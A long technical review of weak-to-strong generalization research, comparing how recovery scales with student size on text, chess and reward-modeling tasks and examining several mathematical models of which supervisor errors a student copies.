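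The direction of the size trend also depends on the measure. With the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, increasing the student from 3.8 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the harm on familiar text from 0.3% to 1.9%. But it also raised the improvement on other text from 2.7% to 3.4% and the improvement in benchmark accuracy from 0.1% to 0.6%. Because accuracy was near 43%, that last increase is only about a fifth of a percentage point, so the change on other text is the stronger evidence.

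This isn't a direct test of weak-to-strong finetuning, because the students also learned from the true next token, and the 8-billion-parameter student usually did best when the smaller teachers' probabilities had only 20% of the weight in the loss. Still, it raises the possibility that the 2023 recovery trends, which all come from test items similar to the training items, might not hold on less familiar items.

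### Text and chess under nearly the same procedure

Uzunoğlu and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They used the same Qwen3 and OLMo 2 students for chess and for five multiple-choice benchmarks on science and everyday social situations. Both experiments used hard labels and nearly the same finetuning settings. Naive recovery on the multiple-choice questions, calculated from the supervisor's accuracy, was 71%, 96%, 93%, 96% and 97% for the Qwen students from smallest to largest, and 91%, 85% and 83% for the OLMo students.

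On chess, as on text questions, recovery rose between the smallest and largest Qwen students and fell between the smallest and largest OLMo students. The direction of the change therefore differed between model families but not between tasks. Recovery on text questions can also rise with hard labels, as it did for Qwen.

That is evidence against a general rule that recovery rises on text and falls on chess, but it doesn't explain the 2023 results. The models cover a much narrower range of sizes than OpenAI's. Students trained on at most 2,000 examples from each question benchmark, compared with 50,000 chess puzzles. The researchers briefly trained the chess supervisors on true labels but used the question supervisors without finetuning.

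Before training, the larger students already answered questions much more accurately than the supervisor. OLMo2-13B scored 73.8%, against 43.1% for its supervisor and 81.2% for the ceiling, so its recovery measured from the supervisor's accuracy would have been 81% with no training. Naive finetuning raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. Measured from each student's own starting accuracy, as in the paper, recovery falls from 91% to 48% and then 12% as the OLMo student grows. For Qwen, it still rises overall, from 71% to 87%.

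A better test would apply both 2023 procedures to both tasks, using one model family with a wide range of sizes.

1. Convert chess puzzles into yes-or-no items, each with a position and a proposed move. Train students on soft labels for two epochs, with early stopping by weak labels.
2. Have students write out their answers to text questions. Train them on hard labels for five epochs without early stopping.
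3. Run each task in its original form as well, with the same number of weakly labeled items in every condition.
4. Record accuracy on true labels throughout training, and report the student's gain and the ceiling alongside recovery.

If recovery on chess still fell under the text procedure, the cause would have to be mainly the task or what the models learned about it during pretraining. If recovery on text fell under the chess procedure, the training and scoring choices would be the more likely cause. The wrong moves in the yes-or-no items would need to be plausible, since obvious blunders would make the task too easy. Even then, judging a proposed move may require different abilities from finding one, so changing the format would also change the task somewhat. No one appears to have published this comparison.

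## What the student already knows and which errors it copies

Even with identical training settings, the three tasks would still differ. A pretrained model may already know most of what one task needs but little of what another needs, and the supervisor's errors may be easier to copy on some tasks than on others. Burns and colleagues examine both possibilities without settling on either. Their open questions include the contrast between text and reward modeling, what makes a concept easy or hard to elicit, and how to define salience well.

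### What prompts and probes find on text

If a model can already do a task, a prompt should be enough to bring the ability out. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven text datasets, including SciQ, CosmosQA and three of the ETHICS sets. They gave each base model a short instruction, such as to respond with 1 if the proposed answer is correct and 0 otherwise, either alone or with five examples that had true labels. Accuracy was poor at most model sizes and rose steeply for the largest models. With five examples, the largest models were about as accurate as with full finetuning on many of the datasets.

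Five examples can't convey much science or social knowledge, so the largest models must have had most of it already. The smaller models either lacked it or could not use it when prompted. On text tasks, the knowledge therefore becomes easier to elicit as the model grows, and the salience explanation of the rising trend depends on this. Prompting with weak labels followed the same pattern, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better.

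However, prompting results on the text tasks may be inflated. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, and they conjecture that this exposure helps prompting more than it helps finetuning.

A second way to measure what the student already knows is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. The probe can only use features that the model learned in pretraining. On a subset of the text datasets, probes averaged 72% accuracy with true labels, and full finetuning averaged 82%. Guessing gives 50%, so the probes achieved about 69% of finetuning's improvement over guessing, which means that most, but not all, of the task could be read from the model's activations.

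On text, the trend with student size looked much the same with probes as with finetuning. A frozen student can't develop new features, so whatever made the larger probe students better was already in their activations before any training on weak labels.

When the team finetuned the student on weak labels and then trained a probe on true labels, the probe reached 78% accuracy, well above naive finetuning alone. Finetuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the student's own output was less accurate than the probe. Salience therefore changes during finetuning, which makes it harder to use salience to explain the result of that finetuning.

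### Chess and human preferences

In chess, the models learned from pretraining games what players rated 1800 or higher tend to play, but solving a puzzle requires finding the best move. The move those players tend to choose is the best one on easy puzzles but not on hard ones.

The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1800 solves a puzzle rated 695 almost every time, a puzzle rated 2000 about 24% of the time, and a puzzle rated 2253 about 7% of the time. These percentages are rough, because the ratings in the pretraining games may not be on the same scale as the puzzle ratings, but they suggest that good answers to hard puzzles were rare in the pretraining data. Still, the models had some relevant knowledge, since their zero-shot accuracy on chess rose with model size.

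Human preferences may be even less accessible to the student than chess moves. The labels record which of two chatbot responses a particular labeler chose, and ordinary text presumably contains few such comparisons. Generative finetuning improves results, as does Anthropic's method of correcting weak labels with the untrained student's own judgments. These gains suggest that students have learned more about preferences than naive finetuning elicits. Neither result shows how accessible preferences are compared with chess moves, or how that changes with student size.

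### Measuring salience separately from recovery

Salience can easily become a circular explanation. If the only evidence that a concept is salient is that students recover it well from weak labels, then "recovery is high because the concept is salient" restates the observation. The explanation is informative only if a researcher measures salience first, without weak labels, and then predicts recovery from it. To account for the 2023 trends, the measure would have to rise with student size on text, fall relative to the ceiling on chess and stay low on reward modeling.

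Zero-shot accuracy is the simplest candidate measure of what the student already knows, and the open-weight experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues allow a partial test of it. The table shows each untrained student's accuracy as a fraction of its ceiling, next to naive recovery, which is measured from the supervisor's accuracy. The text task is the set of five multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Student | Text: untrained accuracy as share of ceiling (%) | Text: recovery (%) | Chess: untrained accuracy as share of ceiling (%) | Chess: recovery (%) |
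|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85 | 71 | 0 | 46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92 | 96 | 0 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89 | 93 | 0 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 96 | 0 | 89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91 | 97 | 0 | 95 |
| OLMo2-1B | 87 | 91 | 0 | 67 |
| OLMo2-7B | 88 | 85 | 0 | 35 |
| OLMo2-13B | 91 | 83 | 0 | 38 |

Zero-shot accuracy and recovery move together for the Qwen students on text, but in opposite directions for the OLMo students. On chess, zero-shot accuracy is zero for every student, while recovery ranges from 35% to 95%. Zero-shot accuracy fails as a measure of chess knowledge because it also depends on knowing how to write the answer.

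Probes avoid this problem because they don't require the model to write anything. A researcher could show a frozen model a position and a proposed move, train a probe on true labels to judge the move, and compare the probe with a finetuned model on the same items. Burns and colleagues report this comparison only for text and only as an average, so it can't yet explain differences between tasks or model sizes.

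### Training on easy items only

A weak supervisor's correct labels are mostly on easy items. Burns and colleagues trained on easy items with true labels to test whether such labels help on hard items, separately from whether wrong labels do damage.

The chess models trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which varied from 800 to 1300. Each model trained on 50,000 puzzles, except at the 800 cutoff, where only 25,000 were available. Even at that cutoff, the models did well on average across all test puzzles and beat their zero-shot accuracy. They often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on those rated 2000 or higher they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

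Text datasets have no such ratings, so the team defined difficulty by model size. An item's difficulty is the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, answers it correctly after training on true labels. If the first, third and fourth of four models, ordered from smallest to largest, are right and the second is wrong, the item's difficulty is the third model's size. The team then trained models on items up to a given difficulty, keeping the number of training items constant.

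Accuracy generally rose with the difficulty cutoff, so easy items were not a full substitute for a complete training set. But large models trained only on easy items often performed well on the whole test set. For small models, accuracy first rose with the cutoff, then fell once the training items became too hard for them.

In a third test, the team had GPT-4 pick the easier item from pairs of text items, then turned its choices into difficulty ratings. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of items generalized very well. However, the ratings are noisy, which leaves some hard items in the easy set. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model.

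These tests make it more plausible that the chess decline comes partly from hard puzzles, where the ceiling may rise most and correct labels on easy puzzles don't help. On text, correct labels on easy items may be enough to bring out the student's ability on harder ones.

The contrast between the chess and text results may partly reflect how they were measured. The chess models also did well on the full test set, and their failure appeared only when the team scored hard puzzles separately. For text items ranked by model size, the team measured accuracy only on the full test set, so a similar failure on hard items could have gone unnoticed. The chess ratings also reflect how hard it is for people to solve a whole sequence of moves, while the text measure reflects how hard an item is for models.

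*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) models the favorable case mathematically. It splits a task into an easy, specialized part and a hard part that many other tasks share, and assumes that the student learned the hard part in pretraining. One step of training on weak labels can then add the easy part while the student keeps the hard one. This model fits text better than chess, where training on easy puzzles left performance on the hardest ones the same or worse. It shows that the mechanism is possible, but whether the student already knows the hard part has to be measured for each task.

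### Agreement falls on all three tasks

The other explanation is how much the student copies the supervisor's errors. Under naive finetuning, the student's agreement with the supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds accuracy, the student must be repeating some errors. If a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 items and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 20 of those 80 shared answers are wrong, so the student repeats at least half of the supervisor's 40 errors.

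Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor less on text, chess and reward modeling tasks. On text, the decline was steepest on items that the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when they measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. The decline surprised them because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels and these students trained without early stopping. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data.

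Agreement fell on every task, so less imitation can't by itself explain why recovery rose on one task and fell on another. Some of the fall on text follows from the accuracy gain, because a student that is 10 points more accurate than its supervisor must give a different answer on at least 10% of items. The accuracy gain explains less of the fall on chess, where students disagreed with their supervisor more often without becoming much more accurate.

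### Why the same disagreement can pay differently

The earlier formula for the student's gain can be rewritten in terms of agreement. As before, $W$ is the supervisor's accuracy and $q$ is the probability that the student is correct when it replaces a wrong answer.

If the student keeps a share $k$ of the supervisor's correct answers and copies a share $c$ of its errors, the student's accuracy is

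$$S = Wk + (1-W)(1-c)\,q,$$

and its agreement with the supervisor is

$$G = Wk + (1-W)\,c.$$

With two possible answers, $q=1$, and subtracting the first equation from the second gives $G - S = (1-W)(2c-1)$. Agreement is therefore higher than student accuracy exactly when the student copies more than half of the supervisor's errors. With the confidence loss, agreement fell below student accuracy in a few of the most successful text settings, so in those runs the student copied fewer than half.

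In chess, $q$ can be far below 1. In an invented example where the two tasks differ only in $q$, a supervisor is right on 60% of items, and the ceilings are 80% for a small student and 85% for a large one. The small student gives a different answer on 20% of the supervisor's errors and 2% of its correct answers, and the large student does so on 40% and 10%.

| Invented case | Agreement (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Recovery (%) |
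|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers ($q=1$), small student | 90.8 | 66.8 | 34 |
| Two answers ($q=1$), large student | 78.0 | 70.0 | 40 |
| Many moves ($q=0.5$), small student | 90.8 | 62.8 | 14 |
| Many moves ($q=0.5$), large student | 78.0 | 62.0 | 8 |

As the student grows, recovery rises on the first task and falls on the second, although the students disagree with the supervisor equally often and on the same kinds of items in both. On the first task, a student that rejects a wrong answer from the supervisor always replaces it with the correct one, so the large student's extra corrections outnumber the correct answers it gives up. On the second task, half of these replacements are also wrong, so the large student makes too few extra corrections to offset the correct answers it loses.

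Let $v$ be the share of the student's disagreements with its supervisor that fall on the supervisor's errors, and let $q$ be the share of those in which the student is right. The student beats its supervisor only when $vq > 1-v$, or $v > 1/(1+q)$. With two possible answers, $q=1$, so more than half of the disagreements must fall on errors. The threshold rises to two-thirds at $q=0.5$ and 77% at $q=0.3$.

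Many chess disagreements may also have no effect on accuracy. When the student replaces the supervisor's wrong move with a different wrong move, its agreement with the supervisor falls but its accuracy doesn't change. If the supervisor solves only 10% of the puzzles, this can happen on the other 90%. This would explain why agreement falls while the accuracy curve stays flat.

All this is an inference from arithmetic, since Burns and colleagues don't report $q$. For chess, they plot only overall agreement, without separating the supervisor's correct moves from its errors. The inference also depends on $q$ not rising too quickly. In the invented chess case, recovery would stay at 14% if about 59% of the large student's replacements were correct instead of 50%, and a better chess model should find the right move more often.

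The later chess results show such an improvement. The share of the supervisor's errors that a student corrects, $(1-c)\,q$, must be at least $(S-W)/(1-W)$. By that bound, calculated from the accuracies Uzunoğlu and colleagues report, the Qwen students, from smallest to largest, corrected at least 4%, 16%, 22%, 29% and 34% of their supervisor's errors, and the OLMo students corrected at least 9%, 12% and 14%. Larger students corrected more in both families, but recovery was lower for the larger OLMo students because their ceilings rose faster.

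Part of the low $q$ in chess may come from the scoring. In their comparison with Stockfish, Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that 66.1% of the supervisor's moves led to a winning mate. If the student finds a different winning move, it is counted as an error.

Reward modeling is a problem for the whole argument because recovery stays near 10%, even though agreement also falls there and each pair has only two possible answers, so $q=1$. The students must therefore disagree with the supervisor's correct answers almost as often as with its errors. In a hypothetical case, a student agrees with its supervisor on 85% of pairs and is one point more accurate. It then corrects the supervisor's errors on 8% of pairs and introduces new ones on 7%. The number of possible answers can help explain why chess differs from text, but not why preferences do. Poor salience could explain that, because a student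 with no clear concept of what labelers prefer has little basis for recognizing which of the supervisor's labels are wrong.

### How often students copy errors on text

Goel and colleagues measured something close to these copying rates on text. They split the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were each right, then measured the trained student's accuracy on each part. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. Each item had two possible answers, so the student copied the supervisor's error the other 28.1% of the time. The student was trained with a confidence loss, and naive finetuning would probably have led to more copying.

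On examples that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student answered correctly 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge the student took from the supervisor, because training on true labels had not produced them. This is evidence against the idea that weak labels only bring out what the larger model already knows. They estimate that a student that combined everything either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right would reach 89.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for the ceiling model alone.

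Goel and colleagues also tested whether the overlap between the supervisor's errors and the untrained student's could predict the gain. Plain agreement is a poor measure of this overlap, because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no items, independently of the other, they agree on 82%. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divided the difference by its largest possible value. Their measure also uses the models' probabilities and, when there are more than two options, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

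By this measure, the correlation between similarity and the student's gain was −0.85. After controlling for the accuracy gap between the models, it weakened to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but similarity accounts for only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. The analysis is correlational and covers only text, so it bears on why some text datasets show larger gains than others. The same measure would be worth applying to chess, to separate students that copy the supervisor's wrong move from those that choose a different wrong move.

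### Equally accurate labels with different errors

To find out whether the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues held label accuracy constant and changed which labels were wrong. The simplest version used linear classifiers on one intermediate-sized model's activations for SciQ. A supervisor received only the first few features of each activation vector and a student received more, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features.

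1. With the supervisor's own labels, the student improved little on the supervisor, and its agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy.
2. With labels that were wrong at random, at the same accuracy, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
3. With a supervisor's labels plus added random errors, the student's accuracy came out close to that of the original supervisor.

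In the third case the student averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. The same label accuracy can therefore lead to almost no recovery or to a great deal, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern the student can fit.

The team then tested the same idea with full finetuning on text. They started from true labels and flipped as many as a given weak supervisor would have got wrong. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the items where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. Recovery varied widely depending on which labels they flipped.

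When the errors were on the longest prompts, the student learned them much faster than it learned a real supervisor's errors, because length is an easy pattern to fit. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training.

These tests show that error structure can change recovery a great deal. To explain the three size trends, the errors would also have to differ between tasks, with chess errors doing more harm as the student grows and text errors doing less. Nobody has measured this for the supervisors in the 2023 experiment, and the falling agreement on all three tasks gives no sign of such a difference.

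Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for students that learn a linear function of the labels under squared error. In one example, they compare two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 when the largest part of the supervisors' error lies in a direction that the student filters out, and 6 when it lies in a direction that the student can represent and so inherits. The proof doesn't cover finetuned language models, but, like the synthetic tests, it shows that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how good its student will be.

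### Putting the weak label in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy. They added a sentence to every text item saying that the writer thinks the answer is correct or incorrect, whichever the supervisor predicted, and then asked for the model's view. The student could now match the weak labels perfectly by repeating a word from its input.

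Average recovery under naive finetuning fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The 0.046 average has an uncertainty of 0.108, and the confidence loss still brought some recovery in several tasks.

This result limits what salience can explain. The pretrained models, the questions and the accuracy of the labels were unchanged, so the students started with the same knowledge of the tasks, yet recovery almost disappeared. Accessible knowledge helps only if using it is easier for the student than fitting the supervisor's errors.

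The rising trend on text may not continue with larger students. The students in the 2023 experiment had no special reason to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, because so much of the training data comes from people. With human supervisors, larger students might therefore copy more errors instead of fewer, and recovery on text could fall with size.

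## What mathematical models predict when the student grows

Simplified mathematical models let researchers calculate exactly which supervisor errors a student copies. In most of them, the student predicts a number, and its loss is the squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Few were designed to study student size, but each implies something about its effect.

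### The disagreement bound

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves, under three assumptions, that the student's gain is at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor.

1. Training finds the function with the lowest squared error on the weak labels.
2. The set of functions the student can learn is convex, so for any two functions in it, every weighted average of them is also in it. This holds if training changes only a final linear layer.
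3. The set contains the true function.

Write $f_W$ for the supervisor, $f_S$ for the trained student and $f^*$ for the true function. Let $L_W$ and $L_S$ be the squared errors of supervisor and student, and let $D=\mathbb{E}[(f_S-f_W)^2]$ be their disagreement. Training projects $f_W$ onto the student's set, which means it picks the closest function there. By convexity, the set also contains $f_S+t(f^*-f_S)$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1, and none of these functions can be closer to $f_W$ than $f_S$ is:

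$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S+t(f^*-f_S)-f_W)^2\big]\ \ge\ D.$$

Expanding the square, subtracting $D$, dividing by $2t$ and letting $t$ go to zero leaves $\mathbb{E}[(f^*-f_S)(f_S-f_W)]\ge 0$. The supervisor's error is therefore

$$L_W = L_S + D + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f^*-f_S)(f_S-f_W)]\ \ge\ L_S + D,$$

and so $L_S\le L_W-D$. If the best function in the student's set has a small squared error $\varepsilon$, the bound loosens by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A limited number of weak labels loosens it further.

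Under the third assumption, the ceiling has no error, so recovery measured in squared error is at least $D/L_W$. With a fixed supervisor, $L_W$ doesn't change, so the guaranteed minimum recovery rises as the student disagrees more with the supervisor. Larger students disagreed more with their supervisor on all three of OpenAI's tasks (text, chess and preferences), so the bound would predict rising recovery on each.

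The prediction fails for chess because a student can replace one wrong move with another. In the bound's setting, any departure from the supervisor brings the student closer to the truth. That geometry doesn't apply to chess moves, because the average of two moves isn't a move. The bound also fails for yes-or-no answers coded as 0 and 1. $D$ would then be the share of items on which the two models differ, and the bound would require every disagreement to correct an error. The reward-modeling results are hard to reconcile with that requirement.

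The bound also doesn't explain why disagreement grows with size. If a larger student can learn every function a smaller one can, its closest function to $f_W$ is at least as close. Disagreement would then fall with size and reach zero once the student can express $f_W$. In language models, disagreement grew instead, which suggests that a larger pretrained model has different representations, not just a larger set of functions it can learn, or that finetuning stops well short of the closest fit.

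For a linear final layer and plentiful weak labels, the same geometry gives an exact formula, even if the student can't express the true function. Let $E$ be the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student's features can express, and $L_C$ the ceiling's squared error. Then

$$L_S=L_C+E,\qquad R=1-\frac{E}{L_W-L_C}.$$

Suppose $L_W=10$. A small student with $L_C=6$ and $E=1$ recovers 75%. If a larger student has $L_C=2$, recovery rises to 81% when $E=1.5$ but falls to 50% when $E=4$. If $E$ is nine-tenths of the gap $L_W-L_C$ at every student size, recovery stays at 10%. All three of OpenAI's trends are therefore possible, and which one occurs depends on how fast the student's ability to express the supervisor's errors grows relative to the gap.

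A researcher could measure $E$ by fitting a linear model from the frozen student's activations to the supervisor's errors. Charikar and colleagues didn't do this for any of the three tasks. They tested the bound on synthetic data, properties of molecules, essay scores and French reviews of public services. In the tests on real data, they varied the supervisor and kept the student fixed.

On synthetic data, the gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. On the three molecule datasets, with eight supervisors each, the student's average error was above $L_W-D$ in all 24 cases. For four of the supervisors on the solubility dataset, $L_W-D$ was negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the correction terms clearly matter there.

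Another of their synthetic tests shows that size alone doesn't make a student strong. When pretraining data was scarce, an eight-layer student learned worse representations than its two-layer supervisor. Its disagreement with the supervisor roughly matched the accuracy it lost.

### Random-feature networks and early stopping

In the disagreement bound, the student improves only because it can't fit the supervisor's function. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it unclear whether the student is really the stronger model, and studies a student that could copy its supervisor exactly.

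The supervisor and the student are both two-layer random-feature networks. The first layer computes fixed random functions of the input, called features, and training adjusts only the weights the second layer uses to add them up. A wider network has more features and can approximate more functions. The supervisor learns from unlimited true labels, so all of its error comes from having too few features. The student is much wider, and the theorems treat its width as infinite.

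Early stopping keeps this student from copying the supervisor. Gradient descent learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. After training time $t$, the student has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern with strength $\lambda$. Suppose the true function has strength 1 and most of the supervisor's error has strength 0.01. At $t=5$, the student has learned 99% of the true function and 5% of that error. By $t=500$, it has also learned 99% of that error. With unlimited training, it matches the supervisor and recovery is zero.

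With a suitable stopping time and a true function made of strong patterns, recovery in squared error can come arbitrarily close to 1 as the supervisor becomes wider, with the student already far wider. The theorems therefore don't describe a trend with student size under a fixed supervisor, though they do imply that recovery levels off as the student approaches infinite width, because its predictions approach a limit. The result for wider supervisors is closer to another of OpenAI's findings, that recovery on text and chess rose with supervisor size.

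Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the student can surpass its supervisor. If the scale is chosen so that always predicting zero has a squared error of 1, then

$$L_S\ \ge\ \frac{\big(\sqrt{1+3L_W}-\sqrt{1-L_W}\big)^2}{4}\ \ge\ \frac34 L_W^2,$$

whatever the student's width or stopping time. The square has a simple origin. An optimally trained supervisor predicts $(1-L_W)f^*$ plus an error uncorrelated with $f^*$. A student that removes all of this error is left with $(1-L_W)f^*$, which has a squared error of $L_W^2$. The table gives values calculated from the first form of the limit, assuming a ceiling without error.

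| Supervisor's squared error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28 |

Under a very weak supervisor, recovery in squared error could therefore stay low however wide the student becomes. The theorem doesn't explain the low recovery OpenAI found in reward modeling, though, because OpenAI measured accuracy, which can behave very differently. Suppose the correct answers are +1 and −1 and $L_W=0.9$. If a student removes all the uncorrelated error, it outputs 0.1 or −0.1, always with the correct sign. It gets every answer right but recovers only 10% in squared error. The supervisor is right only 63% of the time if the uncorrelated error is normally distributed.

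A chain of students can't escape the square either. However many models it contains, the final squared error is at least $L_W^2/4$.

In this model, recovery rises with size only if larger students represent the true function in stronger directions of their activations than the supervisor's errors. Recovery could fall if larger students trained further past their best stopping time. A researcher could test the first condition by comparing how much of the true labels and of the supervisor's errors lies in the strongest directions of the student's activations. Medvedev and colleagues use artificial targets in their simulations and don't make this comparison on text, chess or preferences.

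### Variance and bias in the supervisor's errors

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that the best student width depends on whether variance or bias makes up more of the supervisor's error. Variance is the part that depends on which training examples the supervisor happened to see and on noise in their labels. Bias is the part that remains after averaging over many training sets, and it can come from having too few features.

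Wu and colleagues study a student and a supervisor that each use a limited number of features and examples, and a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights toward zero. They calculate how fast each model's error falls as the supervisor receives more true labels, and they count a student as improving on its supervisor only if its error falls at a faster rate. If the supervisor has the best width and penalty, no student trained on its labels can achieve a faster rate, although a student might still have a somewhat lower error.

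If the supervisor's error is mostly variance, a student can always filter some of it out and so have an error that shrinks faster as the number of true labels grows. With practically unlimited weak labels, this student has to be narrower than its supervisor. For example, suppose $\alpha=2$ and $r=1/2$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly pattern strengths decline and $r$ sets how smooth the target is. With $n$ true labels, a supervisor with $n^{0.6}$ features and a weak penalty has an error that shrinks like $n^{-0.4}$. A student improves on this rate only if its width is between $n^{0.2}$ and $n^{0.6}$. The best width is $n^{1/3}$, where the error shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$. For a million true labels, ignoring constants, the range is about 16 to 4,000 features and the best width is 100.

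As the student widens, its advantage over the supervisor therefore first grows and then disappears. But all of OpenAI's students for the size trend were at least as large as their supervisors, so this case would predict little gain at any size rather than the decline seen in chess. This prediction is closer to the reward-modeling result.

If the error is mostly bias, the student has to be wider than the supervisor to improve the rate, which could produce a rise in recovery like the one on text. The target must also be smooth enough, and a ridge penalty or a limited supply of weak labels must keep the student from fitting all of the supervisor's errors. With unlimited weak labels, this way of improving the rate no longer works.

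A researcher could find out which case applies by training several supervisors of the same size on separate samples of true labels. The differences between their predictions would show the variance, and the error of their average prediction would approximate the bias. Wu and colleagues don't do this for language models, as their experiments use synthetic data and images of handwritten digits.

A small chess model's errors plausibly come mostly from its limited ability rather than from which 50,000 puzzles it trained on. If so, they are mostly bias, and this analysis would suggest that recovery on chess rises as the student grows, the opposite of OpenAI's result.

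### When more weak labels hurt

Limiting the number of weak labels can filter out supervisor errors, even without early stopping or a penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes this effect in a random-feature model where the student is wider than its supervisor. The supervisor again learns from unlimited true labels, and the student trains until it fits the weak labels as closely as it can.

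Let $m$ be the number of weak labels, $N$ the student's width and $p$ the number of input dimensions. The outcome depends on which of these is smallest.

| Smallest quantity | When the student can beat its supervisor | Effect of more weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, $m$ | Only when $m$ is in a limited range | Can help at first, then hurt |
| Student width, $N$ | Only when $N$ is above a threshold | Reduces estimation noise |
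| Input dimensions, $p$ | Never, because it copies the supervisor exactly | None |

Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcer of $m$ and $N$ the active bottleneck. It controls how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. Increasing the other only makes the student's estimates less noisy.

Suppose the inputs have 1,000 dimensions and the student has 500 weak labels. Below a width of 500 features, the student is limited by its width, and it may start to beat its supervisor once it is wide enough. At larger widths, it is limited by the number of labels, so recovery should level off as the student grows. With 2,000 weak labels, any student wider than 1,000 features copies the supervisor exactly, and recovery is zero. The number of weak labels alone can therefore determine whether recovery levels off or collapses as the student grows.

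The model could produce a rise like the one on text if width is the bottleneck and the student grows past the threshold. It could produce a fall like the one on chess if width and weak labels both become plentiful, or a low, flat curve if weak labels are the bottleneck and their number is near the edge of the useful range.

A simple test would repeat a size sweep with several numbers of weak labels and estimate how many independent directions each student's activations have. Zeinalpour and Najafi don't run this test on the three tasks. It is also unclear what should count as width in a finetuned language model, because training changes far more than the final layer.

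They cite one result from language models. According to them, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found in a large distillation study that, beyond some point, adding supervisor-labeled examples made the student overfit to its supervisor and lose its advantage, even when the two models differed greatly in capacity.

Zeinalpour and Najafi also prove that a student can beat a supervisor of the same capacity, trained by the same rule, if the number of weak labels is in the right range. A positive recovery is therefore not enough to show that the student's greater size helped.

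### Pretrained students with knowledge the supervisor lacks

Random features contain no knowledge from pretraining, which is supposed to be a language-model student's main advantage. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes this advantage in two mathematical models.

The first is a linear model in which the student has learned one direction in pretraining. Let $\zeta$ be the correlation between that direction and the true one, from 0 to 1. With a large number of examples, the difference between student and supervisor error approaches

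$$L_S-L_W=\Delta-\zeta^2\Delta_\Gamma,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference without useful pretraining and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is never negative. Without pretraining, the student can't beat a supervisor that has the best ridge penalty. With a large enough $\zeta$, it can. If larger students have a higher $\zeta$ and everything else stays the same, their errors fall.

In the second model, described earlier, a pretrained student learns the easy part of a task and keeps what it already knows about the hard part. In a conversation in an unfamiliar language, for example, vocabulary and grammar are the easy part and logical reasoning is the hard part. After one step of gradient descent, a supervisor that starts from random weights has learned something about the easy part but nothing about the hard part.

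The proof also covers only one training step for the student. Training much longer on the weak labels could make the student forget the hard part, which would be consistent with the chess students that solved fewer puzzles after finetuning than before. But the paper has no theorem for that case, so it doesn't predict how this forgetting would change with student size.

The model can produce any of the three trends, depending on how one assumes $\zeta$ and forgetting change with student size. A rising $\zeta$ could fit the trend for text, more forgetting could fit chess, and a $\zeta$ near zero at every size could fit preferences. The model is therefore weak evidence until someone measures $\zeta$ and forgetting independently, and the paper tests it only on simulated data. One could start by training probes on true labels before and after finetuning, at each student size. Even a measured rise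 in $\zeta$ wouldn't show whether recovery rises or falls, because better pretrained features also lower the ceiling's error.

### How far the models are from finetuned language models

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the disagreement bound from squared error to a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, which OpenAI used to train its students. But a bound on cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. Suppose a supervisor gives the correct chess move a probability of 5% and a wrong move 60%, while the student gives them 30% and 40%. The student's loss on that puzzle is about 1.2, compared with the supervisor's 3.0, yet both models play the wrong move.

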